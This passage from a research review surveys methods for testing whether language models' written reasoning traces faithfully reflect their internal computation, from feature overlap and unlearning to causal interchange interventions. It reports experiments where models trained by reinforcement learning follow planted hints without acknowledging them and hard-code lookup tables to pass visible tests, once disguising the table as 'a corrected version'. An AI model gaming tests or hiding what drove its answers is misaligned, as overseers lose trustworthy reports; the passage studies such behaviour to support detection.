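For example, if features 1, 2 and 3 are active in the direct pass and 2, 3 and 4 after the trace, the Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. To test whether the shared features matter, Wang and colleagues removed them from the hidden state in the direct pass and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

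Δp = P(answer | h) − P(answer | h without the shared features)

They checked this against several controls. Removing the same number of random features active in only one of the two passes had almost no effect. Removing features active only in the direct pass also had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the overall size of the change. Removing some of these features along with the shared ones added little to the effect. These controls are good evidence that the effect did not come simply from disturbing the hidden state.

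They also removed the same number of the strongest features in the direct pass, whether or not those features were also active after the trace. This had a slightly larger effect than removing the features active in both. Whether a feature was also active after the trace therefore predicted its importance no better than its strength did.

Overlap was a poor guide to Δp. Wang and colleagues split their cases at the median of each measure, so half of all cases had a high Δp. Among cases with high CC-SAE, 54% did. Overlap has the same problem as probes, because a concept may be present both with and without a trace but make little difference to the answer.

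The results covered five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Δp varied greatly between layers, by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value from any layer or the average over all layers. The highest value will tend to make a model with erratic results look better than it is. Wang and colleagues also found that some features with a large causal effect corresponded to nothing in the written trace.

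Wang and colleagues describe Δp as a measure of faithfulness, but they calculate it in a pass that contains no trace, so it doesn't test whether the answer came through the trace. A model that always takes its answer from the prompt could use the same features in both passes and score highly. They also removed the shared features from the pass with the trace and found similar effects, but this doesn't show whether the information in those features came from the trace or the prompt.

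The study used only cases where the model gave the same answer directly and after the trace. This excluded the cases where the trace most clearly made a difference. The researchers also looked only at the answer position, so they did not follow how the model produced the trace.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

When an experimenter deletes a reasoning step from the text, the model's weights may still contain the information in that step. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek and colleagues (2025) instead change the weights to remove that information. They train the model to make one step less probable, with a penalty that keeps its other predictions close to the original ones. Zaman and Srivastava used this method as their forgetting test.

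Tutek and colleagues report that the intervention removed the information in the target step, while the models' other behaviour and their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, stayed largely the same. Without these checks, a changed answer might mean only that the training had damaged the model.

Zaman and Srivastava count a step as faithful if unlearning it changes the answer the model gives when it doesn't write a trace. They count a whole trace as faithful if any of its steps is, which favours long traces. If unlearning each step had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a ten-step trace would count as faithful about 40% of the time.

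The test shows that the answer depends on knowledge the trace mentions. It also gives no direct evidence that the model read its trace, because the scored answer comes from a run without one. Suppose a model answers a question from memory and then writes down the facts it used. The trace would pass the test and might accurately explain the answer, even though the model did not need to write it to answer.

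### Comparing circuits with the written steps

An attribution graph traces a prediction back through the model's internal features. To build one, researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable approximation made of features similar to those in a sparse autoencoder. Each arrow's weight is the strength of the source feature times its linear influence on the target. The graph can therefore show where a particular number came from, which a lens cannot.

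Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such graphs in 2025 to study arithmetic. One graph showed the model working backwards from the hint in the trigonometry problem described earlier. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working out the root, as it had written in its trace. The written steps looked like ordinary arithmetic in both cases. Because the graphs come from an approximation of the model, researchers still need to change the features in the original model to confirm what the graphs show.

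In May 2026, Shen and colleagues tried to automate the comparison between circuits and written steps. They built a small circuit for each sentence of a trace from Llama-3.1-8B and used a neural network to turn each circuit into a vector. They connected the sentences into a graph by linking neighbours and sentences with similar vectors, and built a second graph of the same kind for the written trace. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two graphs, which depends on both the content of the sentences and the links between them.

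Selecting a few tokens per sentence made this practical. It cut peak memory use by about half compared with an earlier method, which traced every token and ran out of memory on two of the four datasets.

However, the score compares the computation with the text only indirectly. Both graphs come from inside the model, since the graph for the written trace uses the model's hidden states from layer 15. Shen and colleagues also trained the system to give small distances for traces that human annotators had labelled faithful and large distances for those labelled unfaithful. The annotators had based their labels on visible signs. A large distance therefore means that a trace resembles ones that people judged unfaithful, but it doesn't identify what caused the answer.

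### Models that reason in vectors

Some experimental models reason without writing out their steps. Coconut, for example, feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. CODI learns to match hidden states from a model that writes out its reasoning. These models have no written reasoning for the answer to depend on, which makes it easier to study how the answer depends on hidden states.

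In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested both designs with six vector steps. They set one step to zero, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer changed. On grade-school word problems, this changed up to about 20% of answers in several models, and sometimes more. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Steps in the middle often had the largest effect.

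They also measured how much changing one step affected later ones. In models that wrote their reasoning, the main influence usually went from each step to the next. In the vector models, it often skipped steps, sometimes going straight from an early step to the last. Reading such steps in order would misrepresent how the information moved.

Changing a step shows that it matters, but not which of the model's stored objects carries the information. To find out, Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, copied different objects from one run into another. In their example, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 balls in total. In a second problem, 11 red balls remain. If an object copied from the second run into the first carries the number of red balls, the first run should add 11 to its own 8 blue balls and answer 19. Neither run would normally answer 19, so the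 model can't get it by copying the second run's answer.

The keys in a model's KV cache help determine which positions the model attends to, and the values hold the information it takes from them. In a small CODI model based on GPT-2, copying the values from the vector steps produced the predicted answer in nearly every case. Copying only the keys or only the current hidden state had much weaker effects.

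Several controls supported this result. Transfer was much weaker between runs that shared only the final answer or part of the calculation. Values from the last position alone produced the predicted answer 20% of the time, close to chance with four candidate answers, but values from the last three or more positions produced it at least 98% of the time. When the researchers replaced the values in the later layers with ones from an unrelated problem, the model kept its original answer only 21% of the time.

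The result did not hold for all models trained in the same way. Ding and colleagues trained three new CODI models that also solved the problems accurately. In these models, copying the values from the two layers that had been most important produced the predicted answer only 5–14% of the time.

In larger models, with 8 billion parameters, copying the keys and values from the vector steps had no effect. Copying those from the prompt produced the predicted answer almost every time, even when done before the vector steps began. Erasing the prompt's entries after the vector steps also destroyed the answer, while erasing the vector steps' entries did not. The models may have computed the answer while processing the prompt, or used the prompt again when producing the answer. In either case, the positions set aside for reasoning did not store the information that determined the answer.

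## Checking the measures on cases where the cause is known

A faithfulness measure gives each trace a score, but researchers can check that score only if they already know the trace's true cause. Bastings and colleagues knew the cause for their text classifiers because they had planted the tokens that decided the label. The cause is harder to establish for reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues point out in their study of shared concepts that every existing measure is only a proxy when nobody knows the model's underlying reasoning.

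Researchers have therefore used four substitutes. They have compared models that differ in how often they acknowledge a hint, followed models through training that rewards a shortcut, trained models to fail in a chosen way, and collected labeled traces.

### Ranking two models

Jia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B questions from GPQA with and without a hint, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. The judges found an acknowledgement in 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces and 54.3% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's, so a good measure should rate Qwen3-8B as more faithful.

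Answer entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec all ranked the models in the same order. Qwen3-8B had lower entropy, a lower Grad-DE and a higher Grad-Nec. KL-Nec reversed the order because blocking the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less.

This is a weak test because it ranks only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also shares of the same total, so one usually falls when the other rises, and their agreement is little more evidence than a single success. The differences were statistically significant, but this shows only that the models differ on the measure, not that faithfulness is the cause. If Qwen3-8B wrote longer traces, for example, that could lower its Grad-DE and raise its Grad-Nec. A fairer test would compare traces that acknowledge the hint with traces from the same model that do not.

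The standard used to check the measures is itself a hint test, so it shows only whether a trace mentions the hint, and its results depend on the classifiers that judge the trace. Young reports that, for hints based on someone's opinion, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

KL-Nec may even have been accurate here. It is low whenever a model can rely on the prompt instead of the trace, and the hint was still in the prompt when Jia and colleagues blocked the trace.

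### Training runs with a planted shortcut

Jia and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks where they knew which shortcut was available. In this kind of training, a model writes several responses to each prompt and becomes more likely to write responses like those that scored above average.

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved multiplication and division problems that came with a Stanford professor's guess. The guess was right 75% of the time, so the model could earn about 75% of the reward by copying it. In the second, Gemma 3 4B and 12B repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing the tests shown in the prompt. As a shortcut, they could write a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test, but the table would fail on hidden tests. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000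 mathematics problems. Its prompts included wrong hints only during testing.

The experiment compared ordinary training with four variants that changed the step that updates the model's weights. The model still wrote its responses and earned its rewards in the usual way.

| Change | What happens during the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | The answer tokens attend to the prompt as usual, but the learning signal does not flow back along those connections |
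| CoT Gradient | Only the trace positions contribute directly to the change in weights |
| FACT | A small shift to the prompt's hidden states, chosen to increase the model's loss, forces the model to learn to cope with it |

With ordinary training, the arithmetic model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its traces seldom contained the hint's value. All four changes made the value appear much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model substantially more accurate when the hint was wrong. However, counting every appearance of the value overstates how often the traces mention the hint, because a trace that works out the right answer will also contain the value of any correct hint.

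To see whether the mentions affected the answer, Jia and colleagues altered the hint separately in the prompt and in the trace. They reversed its sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, then measured how far the answer probabilities moved. They combined the two KL divergences into an index:

(KL from changing the trace − KL from changing the prompt) / (KL from changing the trace + KL from changing the prompt)

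The index is 1 if only the trace matters and −1 if only the prompt does. Divergences of 0.3 for the trace and 0.1 for the prompt would give an index of 0.5. With ordinary training, the index became increasingly negative. It stayed near or above zero with CoT Gradient and the two masks, while FACT improved it less consistently.

This check is closer to a causal test than the study's other measures but, like KL-DE, it shows only how far the answer moved. If a model copies a hint of 40 from its trace, doubling the hint in the trace should change the answer to 80, but the index doesn't show whether the new answer is 80. The check also can't be applied to a trace that never states the hint's value, because there is nothing to alter. Counting such traces as having no effect would make the index partly a measure of how often traces mention the hint.

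In code repair, every version of the model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became common. After ordinary training or training with the gradient mask, the traces almost never contained the table. After training with any of the other three changes, they contained it much more often, most consistently with CoT Gradient. Results for the 12B model were similar.

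In one example, the prompt told the model not to hard-code the tests. The model trained with FACT wrote out the whole table in its trace anyway, but introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. An auditor who read the code would catch the shortcut, but might miss it by reading only the sentences around the code.

On DAPO-Math, Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training with CoT Gradient. The two models were about equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often. As ordinary training went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge the hints it followed. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it at least implicitly. In both this experiment and the code repair one, CoT Gradient made the shortcut easier to see but did not eliminate it.

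Answer entropy, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec broadly moved with these changes in behaviour. Code repair is the most informative case because the gradient mask failed to make the shortcut visible. Grad-DE was lower for the three versions that tended to write out their tables than for the two that did not. A random ranking of the five versions would separate the two groups this way one time in ten.

The agreement is weaker evidence when training directly changes what a measure records. In the arithmetic and code experiments, FACT trained the model to withstand small shifts in the prompt's embeddings, and Grad-DE measures how sensitive the answer is to such shifts. FACT should therefore lower Grad-DE whether or not it makes traces more faithful. Writing the table in the trace makes the trace longer and lets any reader predict the final program. Both gradient shares and the entropy could improve for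 these reasons, even if the model did not copy its program from the trace. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns more generally that training for one measure of faithfulness may not improve others.

### Models trained to fail in a known way

Liu and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think to show particular faults, using 5,000 examples for each of three tasks: finding the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. Another model, Qwen3-4B, solved 15–18% of these problems without a trace and at least 92.5% with one, so a trace normally helps.

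| Model | Training examples | Expected necessity | Expected paraphrasability | Expected substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Original traces | Positive | Near zero | Positive |
| Post-hoc | Original traces, with the answer already in the prompt | Near zero | No prediction | No prediction |
| Encoded | Traces in which a fixed code replaces numbers and task words | Positive | Negative | Positive |
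| Internalised | Traces about an unrelated task, followed by the right answer | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |

The three measures compare the answer's probability after the original trace, p, with its probability after a change. Let p_none be the probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason, p_para the probability after another model paraphrases the trace, and p_irr the probability after a trace of equal length from an unrelated task. Then

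Necessity = (log p − log p_none) / −(log p + log p_none)

Paraphrasability = (log p_para − log p) / −(log p_para + log p)

Substantivity = (log p − log p_irr) / −(log p + log p_irr)

All three ratios lie between −1 and 1. They magnify small changes to near-certain answers, which barely affect KL divergence. If removing the trace lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is 0.91. If it lowers the probability only from 0.999 to 0.99, necessity is still 0.82, although the model would almost always give the same answer.

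Each measure detected its target fault. On all three tasks, necessity fell in the post-hoc model, paraphrasability in the encoded model and substantivity in the internalised model, compared with the model before training. The paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and later weakened on the grid task. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train the encoded and internalised models without losing accuracy, which may explain some scores that did not match their predictions.

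The prompts made some of these tests easy to pass. When Liu and colleagues measured necessity in the post-hoc model, they told it the correct answer and asked it not to reason. Even a healthy model could repeat an answer it had just read, so a score near zero does not show that the model had learned to rationalise. The change during training is better evidence, provided that the starting model received the same prompt. For the internalised model, the substantivity test replaced one irrelevant trace with another of the kind the model had learned to write. A score near zero confirms that the measure works as designed, but it was the expected result.

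Choosing the training data also doesn't establish what the model computes. Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning written after the answer is given cannot help the model derive it. The post-hoc model can simply copy the supplied answer, but the researchers don't know that it always does. It could instead ignore that answer and do the calculation, or copy its final answer from the end of its trace.

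In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) controlled the cause by changing what a model believes. In their example, one copy of a model believes that Berlin is the capital of France, and another believes that London is. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A measure succeeds if it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance.

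The measures were tested on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that combine several facts. The results varied greatly. Replacing each explanation with filler identified the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs with Qwen2.5-7B but only 28% with Gemma-2-9B. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure, beating chance in five of eight combinations of model and task. No measure did significantly better than chance on questions that combined several facts.

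These results depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava made most of them by adding the new fact to the prompt, then checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It usually did for fact-checking, but did so less than half the time for analogies, so the cause in the analogy cases was not really known. The main experiment also tested only whether a measure can identify a matching synthetic explanation. Synthetic explanations are easier to control than traces a model writes itself, but less like what an auditor reads.

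### Benchmarks with labelled traces

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 traces that four models had written without any planted fault. The questions covered logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each trace independently, discussed the cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded cases they could not resolve. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, but it was measured after the discussions.

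The experts labelled over 300 traces as unfaithful, using visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, and leave it to future work to establish whether the signs match it. The labels are therefore careful judgements of plausibility, not faithfulness, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. If a trace skips a step, the model may have skipped it in its computation too, and the trace would then be accurate.

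Shen and colleagues tried eleven detection methods. Language models acting as judges generally agreed best with the labels, which is unsurprising because both the judges and the experts worked from the text. Tests that altered the trace or the question gave uneven results. For example, adding mistakes worked fairly well on algebra problems for the two smaller models but poorly on several other combinations of model and task.

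Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the labels were closely tied to whether the answer was correct. Of 340 unfaithful traces, 233 (69%) ended in a wrong answer. They scored each detection method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random unfaithful trace as more suspicious than a random faithful one, where guessing gives 0.5. Calling every trace with a wrong answer unfaithful scored 0.70, which matched or beat every specialised measure they tested. GPT-4o mini as a judge scored 0.78.

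A detector could therefore score well mainly by spotting wrong answers. To rule this out, Angdembay and colleagues analysed right and wrong answers separately. The judge scored 0.83 on right answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. Several other measures were somewhat informative on right answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong ones.

One measure removes each step in turn and treats a large change in the answer's probability as a sign of faithfulness. Its AUROC was 0.35, so it tended to rate unfaithful traces as more faithful than faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover its answer when a step is missing, while an answer supported by a rationalisation may depend heavily on each step. The measure would make the same error on the toy model that uses its trace but can fall back on the prompt. The labels may also be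 wrong, because the experts could not see which steps the model had used.

BonaFide, a benchmark that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva introduced in 2026, uses experiments to label traces. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes tasks in the benchmark whose outputs show which intermediate computations must have occurred. This is stronger evidence than a reader's impression, but only tasks built this way provide it. Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that measures based on altering the trace performed worse than chance against these labels.

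Wang and colleagues used a different part of BonaFide to test VERITAS, their detector based on the Jacobian lens. In this part, a hint points to a wrong answer, and the benchmark includes only traces that end in that answer. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it does not mention the hint or invents another source. Of the 1,016 traces from ten models, 87.5% are unfaithful. The hint is a likely cause of these answers, but the labels are again based only on whether a trace mentions it.

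VERITAS learns from labelled examples which patterns in the lens's output are associated with faithful traces. The table compares it with simpler methods. Methods that need a model's internals use hidden states from Qwen3-4B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Method | BonaFide | FaithCoT-Bench, average of four question sets |
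|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the text | 56.5% | 54.2% |
| Answering before the trace is complete | 53.7% | 62.5% |
| Language model as judge | 58.1% | 57.4% |
| Following the answer's probability through the trace | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| Probe on the last trace token | 81.9% | 59.2% |
| VERITAS | 85.2% | 72.3% |

The ordinary probe scored close to VERITAS on BonaFide but did much worse on FaithCoT-Bench. VERITAS's lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues reported its best-scoring combination of features, while the probe used one fixed layer. The judges were also small, and one based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.5% on BonaFide, worse than guessing, although it only had to decide whether a trace disclosed the hint.

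More importantly, Wang and colleagues fed each finished trace to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded that model's hidden states. A different model had usually written the trace, so VERITAS did not examine the computation that produced most of these answers. The recorded states can show how the second model represents the text, including signs a human reader might miss, but not whether the original model took its answer from the trace, the prompt or an early guess. A fairer test of that would use hidden states recorded while the original model was writing.

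Trained detectors also lose accuracy on new material. When Wang and colleagues trained VERITAS on one FaithCoT-Bench question set and tested it on another, it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy. At that rate, a detector that scores 72% on familiar questions would score about 64% on new ones. Since guessing gives 50%, it would lose more than a third of its advantage over chance.

### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

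A detector may succeed on a deliberately trained fault by picking up other traces of the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers compared each model's hidden states with those of the original model on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent given this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only question the models.

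This is a serious problem for probes, because a probe might separate a model trained to rationalise from a healthy one by detecting the subject or style of its training data, and then fail on a model that rationalises for other reasons. Liu and colleagues' measures do not read hidden states, so they are less exposed to this problem, but the group's models also had narrow training. In the 2025 study, mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the marks, although it sometimes weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to train.

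Angdembay and colleagues tested whether constructed failures help detect the ones in FaithCoT-Bench. They first told seven models to justify a supplied answer, much as Liu and colleagues had done for their post-hoc model. Linear probes could distinguish these rationalisations from ordinary solutions in every model. But such probes did not transfer reliably to the human-labelled traces from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama's wrong answers, the average AUROC across layers was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

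They had more success with failures produced by hints. They took problems that a model had got wrong, added a hint towards the right answer, and kept the traces that switched to it without mentioning the hint. Probes trained on these traces averaged 0.62 on Llama's human-labelled wrong answers. The same method failed for Qwen when the hints were on mathematics problems. With hints on logic questions, the probes transferred for Qwen but not for Llama. Hints may therefore produce failures closer to the labelled ones than instructions do, but the result depends heavily on the model and the questions.

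Some traces labelled as hint-induced may be honest solutions. When Angdembay and colleagues gave the models the same problems again without a hint, the models solved 59% of them on a single new attempt. Using only problems that a model repeatedly gets wrong would reduce this error, but would leave fewer and less typical examples.

The labels in FaithCoT-Bench are also uncertain, because a probe that fails to match them may still detect real rationalisation that the experts could not see. The DAPO-Math experiment avoids this problem by testing models with hints that were not in their training. It gives some evidence that a change in training can make a new shortcut more visible. But the researchers planted that shortcut too, stating it plainly in the prompt, and a model may write less openly about an influence that is harder to put into words.

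## What a stronger causal test would have to show

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 6 + 5, and it writes "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107" and answers 107. A reader will assume the model worked out the product and then added 5. To test this, an experimenter chooses a hidden state that supposedly holds the product. They run the model on 16 × 6 + 5, where the product is 96, and copy the corresponding state into the first run. If the state holds the product and the model adds 5 to it, the model should now answer 101. The experimenter records this prediction before copying the state.

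Researchers call this an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a hypothesis about the model's algorithm determines what the new answer should be. The source run supplies the state, and the base run receives it.

### Causal abstraction

The algorithm "multiply, then add" has only a few variables, while a network has a huge number of interacting values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

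Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe how to test this. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small causal model, match each of its variables to a location in the network, and then swap states at those locations. Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, swapping the state for x + y should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. For a × b + c, the equivalent prediction is

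predicted answer = a′ × b′ + c

where a′ and b′ come from the source and c from the base.

If such predictions hold for every pair of inputs, the location both contains the intermediate result and plays the expected part in the calculation. A probe cannot show that the location plays that part. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

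Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output. A network can score poorly even if it always gives the right answer in normal use. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but gives the predicted output on only 26 of 32 swaps (81.25%).

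The test can also separate networks that use an algorithm from those that don't. Geiger and colleagues trained a BERT-based network and an LSTM to judge how pairs of sentences relate logically. The BERT-based network was 88% accurate and partly matched an algorithm that combines the sentences phrase by phrase. The LSTM was 46% accurate and showed none of the algorithm's structure.

### Predicting the new answer

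Almost any damage to a network can lower its accuracy, but few kinds of damage would make it give a specific predicted answer, such as 101. A test that correctly predicts the new answer is therefore much stronger than one that measures only a drop in accuracy. The mediation index of Sathyanarayanan and colleagues measures only a drop.

However, a successful prediction may fit more than one hypothesis. The source 16 × 6 + 5 is a poor choice because the model would also answer 101 if the copied state held the source's final answer, 101. It would give the same answer if the state held only the first factor, 16, because it would then calculate 16 × 6 + 5. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for four possible sources, with 17 × 6 + 5 as the base.

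| Source | If the state holds the product | If it holds the first factor | If it holds the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 6 + 5 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 16 × 6 + 8 | 101 | 101 | 104 |
| 32 × 3 + 8 | 101 | 197 | 104 |
| 34 × 3 + 8 | 107 | 209 | 110 |

Only the last two sources distinguish all three hypotheses. Ding and colleagues separate rival hypotheses similarly in their test with red and blue balls, using control sources that preserve only one feature of the full calculation, such as its final answer.

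### Matched controls and natural states

The source 34 × 3 + 8 also serves as a control. Its product is 102, as in the base, so the swap should leave the answer at 107. If the answer changes, either the swap has disturbed the model or the state carries something besides the product. Another control is to swap an equal number of states that should not matter.

The replacement states should also resemble ones that the model normally produces. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name, and the other replaces the name with "The Colosseum". The researchers then restored the original states a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. In GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise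 as with replacement, so the choice of corruption could change which layers seemed important.

Noise also produced a misleading result in a smaller GPT-2 model. One attention head appeared to harm performance on a task about names, although earlier work had found that it helped. The head did not appear harmful when the researchers replaced the name instead of adding noise. The researchers suggest that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend replacing words with similar ones.

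*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on the theory, interprets a swap only if some real input produces the swapped-in state. This rules out arbitrary vectors, but the combination of state and prompt may still be unnatural. After the swap, the model has a product of 96, but the prompt still asks for 17 × 6. If the model detects the conflict and recalculates, it will answer 107, and the state will look less important than it is. The control with 34 × 3 + 8 cannot reveal this because it creates no such conflict.

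Ding and colleagues faced a similar problem when they copied only the keys or only the values from another run. They acknowledge that a normal run would not produce this mixture, so they also copied keys and values together and checked what the model wrote when it continued freely.

### Necessity and sufficiency of a state

Necessity and sufficiency can apply to hidden states as well as traces. A hidden state is sufficient if inserting it is enough to produce the predicted change, and necessary if the model cannot keep its original answer without it.

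A successful swap to 101 shows that the state can carry a new product to the answer, but not that the model needs the state to reach 107. The model might use the product when the state contains one and otherwise recalculate it from the prompt. To test whether the model needs the state, the experimenter could replace it with a state from a similar run without a multiplication, which has no usable product, and see whether the model still answers 107.

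Heimersheim and Nanda explain why one kind of test can miss what the other finds. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, and occurs with a clean prompt but not with a corrupted one.

| Test | If the model needs both A and B | If either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A from the clean run into the corrupted run | The behaviour does not return | The behaviour returns |
| Copy A from the corrupted run into the clean run | The behaviour disappears | The behaviour remains |

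Testing for sufficiency alone would miss component A when the model needs both A and another component, and testing for necessity alone would miss A when either component is enough.

Ding and colleagues set thresholds for both sufficiency and necessity. The model must first solve at least 80% of the problems normally, and if it doesn't, they draw no conclusion about the mechanism. For sufficiency, copying the chosen part of the cache must produce the predicted answer at least 80% of the time, while copying the main competing part must do so at most 25% of the time. For necessity, replacing the chosen part with material from an unrelated problem must reduce how often the model keeps its original answer by at least 50 percentage points, and replacing other parts must have a much smaller effect. Of their two main GPT-2 models, only one met the standard for necessity, although the values from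 the vector steps were sufficient in both.

### Redundant causes

Like deletion tests, swaps made one at a time can miss redundant causes, such as two copies of the product when either one is enough for the model to answer 107.

Theories of causation have long faced this problem too. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for interpreting networks, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which an event depends on a cause if it would have happened with the cause and would not have happened without it. When either of two copies of the product is enough to produce the answer, the answer depends on neither copy by this definition, although it does depend on the pair.

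The experimenter therefore has to swap several states at once. If swapping either state alone leaves the answer at 107 but swapping both gives 101, the two are redundant. The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidate states form 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups. In an example from Geiger and colleagues' 2023 paper, a task has only 81 possible inputs, but fixing one intermediate variable allows 81² (6,561) combinations of base and source inputs, and fixing two variables from separate sources allows 81³ (531,441).

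Joint swaps can also include too much. Copying every state from the source would reproduce the source run. With 32 × 3 + 8 as the source, this mistake is easy to detect because the model would answer 104 instead of 101. Ding and colleagues swap the whole cache only to get an upper bound, and they attribute the effect to the smallest separate part that passes their tests.

Swapping a state also changes everything later layers compute from it. Path patching restricts the change to one connection. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for telling whether one component affects the output through a second component, or affects it directly while the second only strengthens or weakens the signal. An auditor could use path patching to test whether the product reaches the answer directly or through the positions of later trace words.

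### Agreement with the written trace

An experimenter could find the product in a hidden state and confirm that it controls the answer without learning anything about the trace. To test whether the trace reflects that state, they can change the product in it from 102 to 96 just before the model writes the product. If the trace does reflect it, the model should now write "17 × 6 = 96, and 96 + 5 = 101". If the model still writes 102 and 107 but then answers 101, the trace no longer describes how it got the answer.

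Even if the text and the answer change together, the model might have derived both from its hidden state. To test whether the answer depends on the text, the experimenter can insert the written product themselves and make the model answer immediately afterwards.

| Product in the hidden state | Product in the text | Answer if it comes from the text | Answer if it comes from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
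| 96 | 96, written by the model | 101 | 101 |
| 96 | 102, inserted | 107 | 101 |
| 102 | 96, inserted | 101 | 107 |

The last two rows distinguish the routes, but they also create a conflict that the model may detect and correct, as with any edited trace. An answer of 107 in the second row could mean that the model used the text, or that it recalculated the product from the prompt. The third row helps because a model that recalculates would answer 107 there too, while one that uses the text would answer 101.

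Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, demonstrates why an experimenter needs to look inside the model. Belay built small networks that take four numbers, a, b, c and d, each from 0 to 15, and must pass through two intermediate states:

z₂ = (a + b + c) mod 16

z₃ = (5z₂ + d) mod 16

answer = z₃ mod 8

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. Adding 8 to z₂ also raises z₃ by 8, but the last step removes the difference. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), z₂ is 4, z₃ is 5 and the answer is 5. If the experimenter changes z₂ to 12, z₃ becomes 13 but the answer is still 5. A test that recorded only the final answer would miss this change, so a strong test should also include predictions of the intermediate results.

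Each run came with a short written report. In one pair of runs, both reports gave z₂ as 4, although it was 2 in one run and 10 in the other. Two runs can therefore have the same prompt, answer and stated steps but different internal states, and a reader could not tell them apart from those steps. Because Belay had fixed the numbers in the reports, the example does not show a model misdescribing its own reasoning.

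Belay then made the word choice in each report depend slightly on the recorded value of z₂, such as whether the report began with "Here" or "Now". A detector with access to the secret pattern identified the right state in both runs of all 128 pairs in each of four evaluations. This works only if the software that records the states is trustworthy, and Belay did not test whether the pattern survives editing or paraphrase. The evidence comes from the added pattern and the recording system rather than from the meaning of the text.

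Belay designed these networks so that they had to use z₂. It also trained three small transformers on the answers alone, and all three solved the task perfectly. In the one Belay examined, linear probes at 20 locations identified z₂ at most 23.8% of the time. Chance was 6.25%, and Belay required 70%. The information may have been spread out or encoded in a form that linear probes cannot read. Without a suitable state to swap, Belay could not run the causal test, and the same may happen with an ordinary language model.

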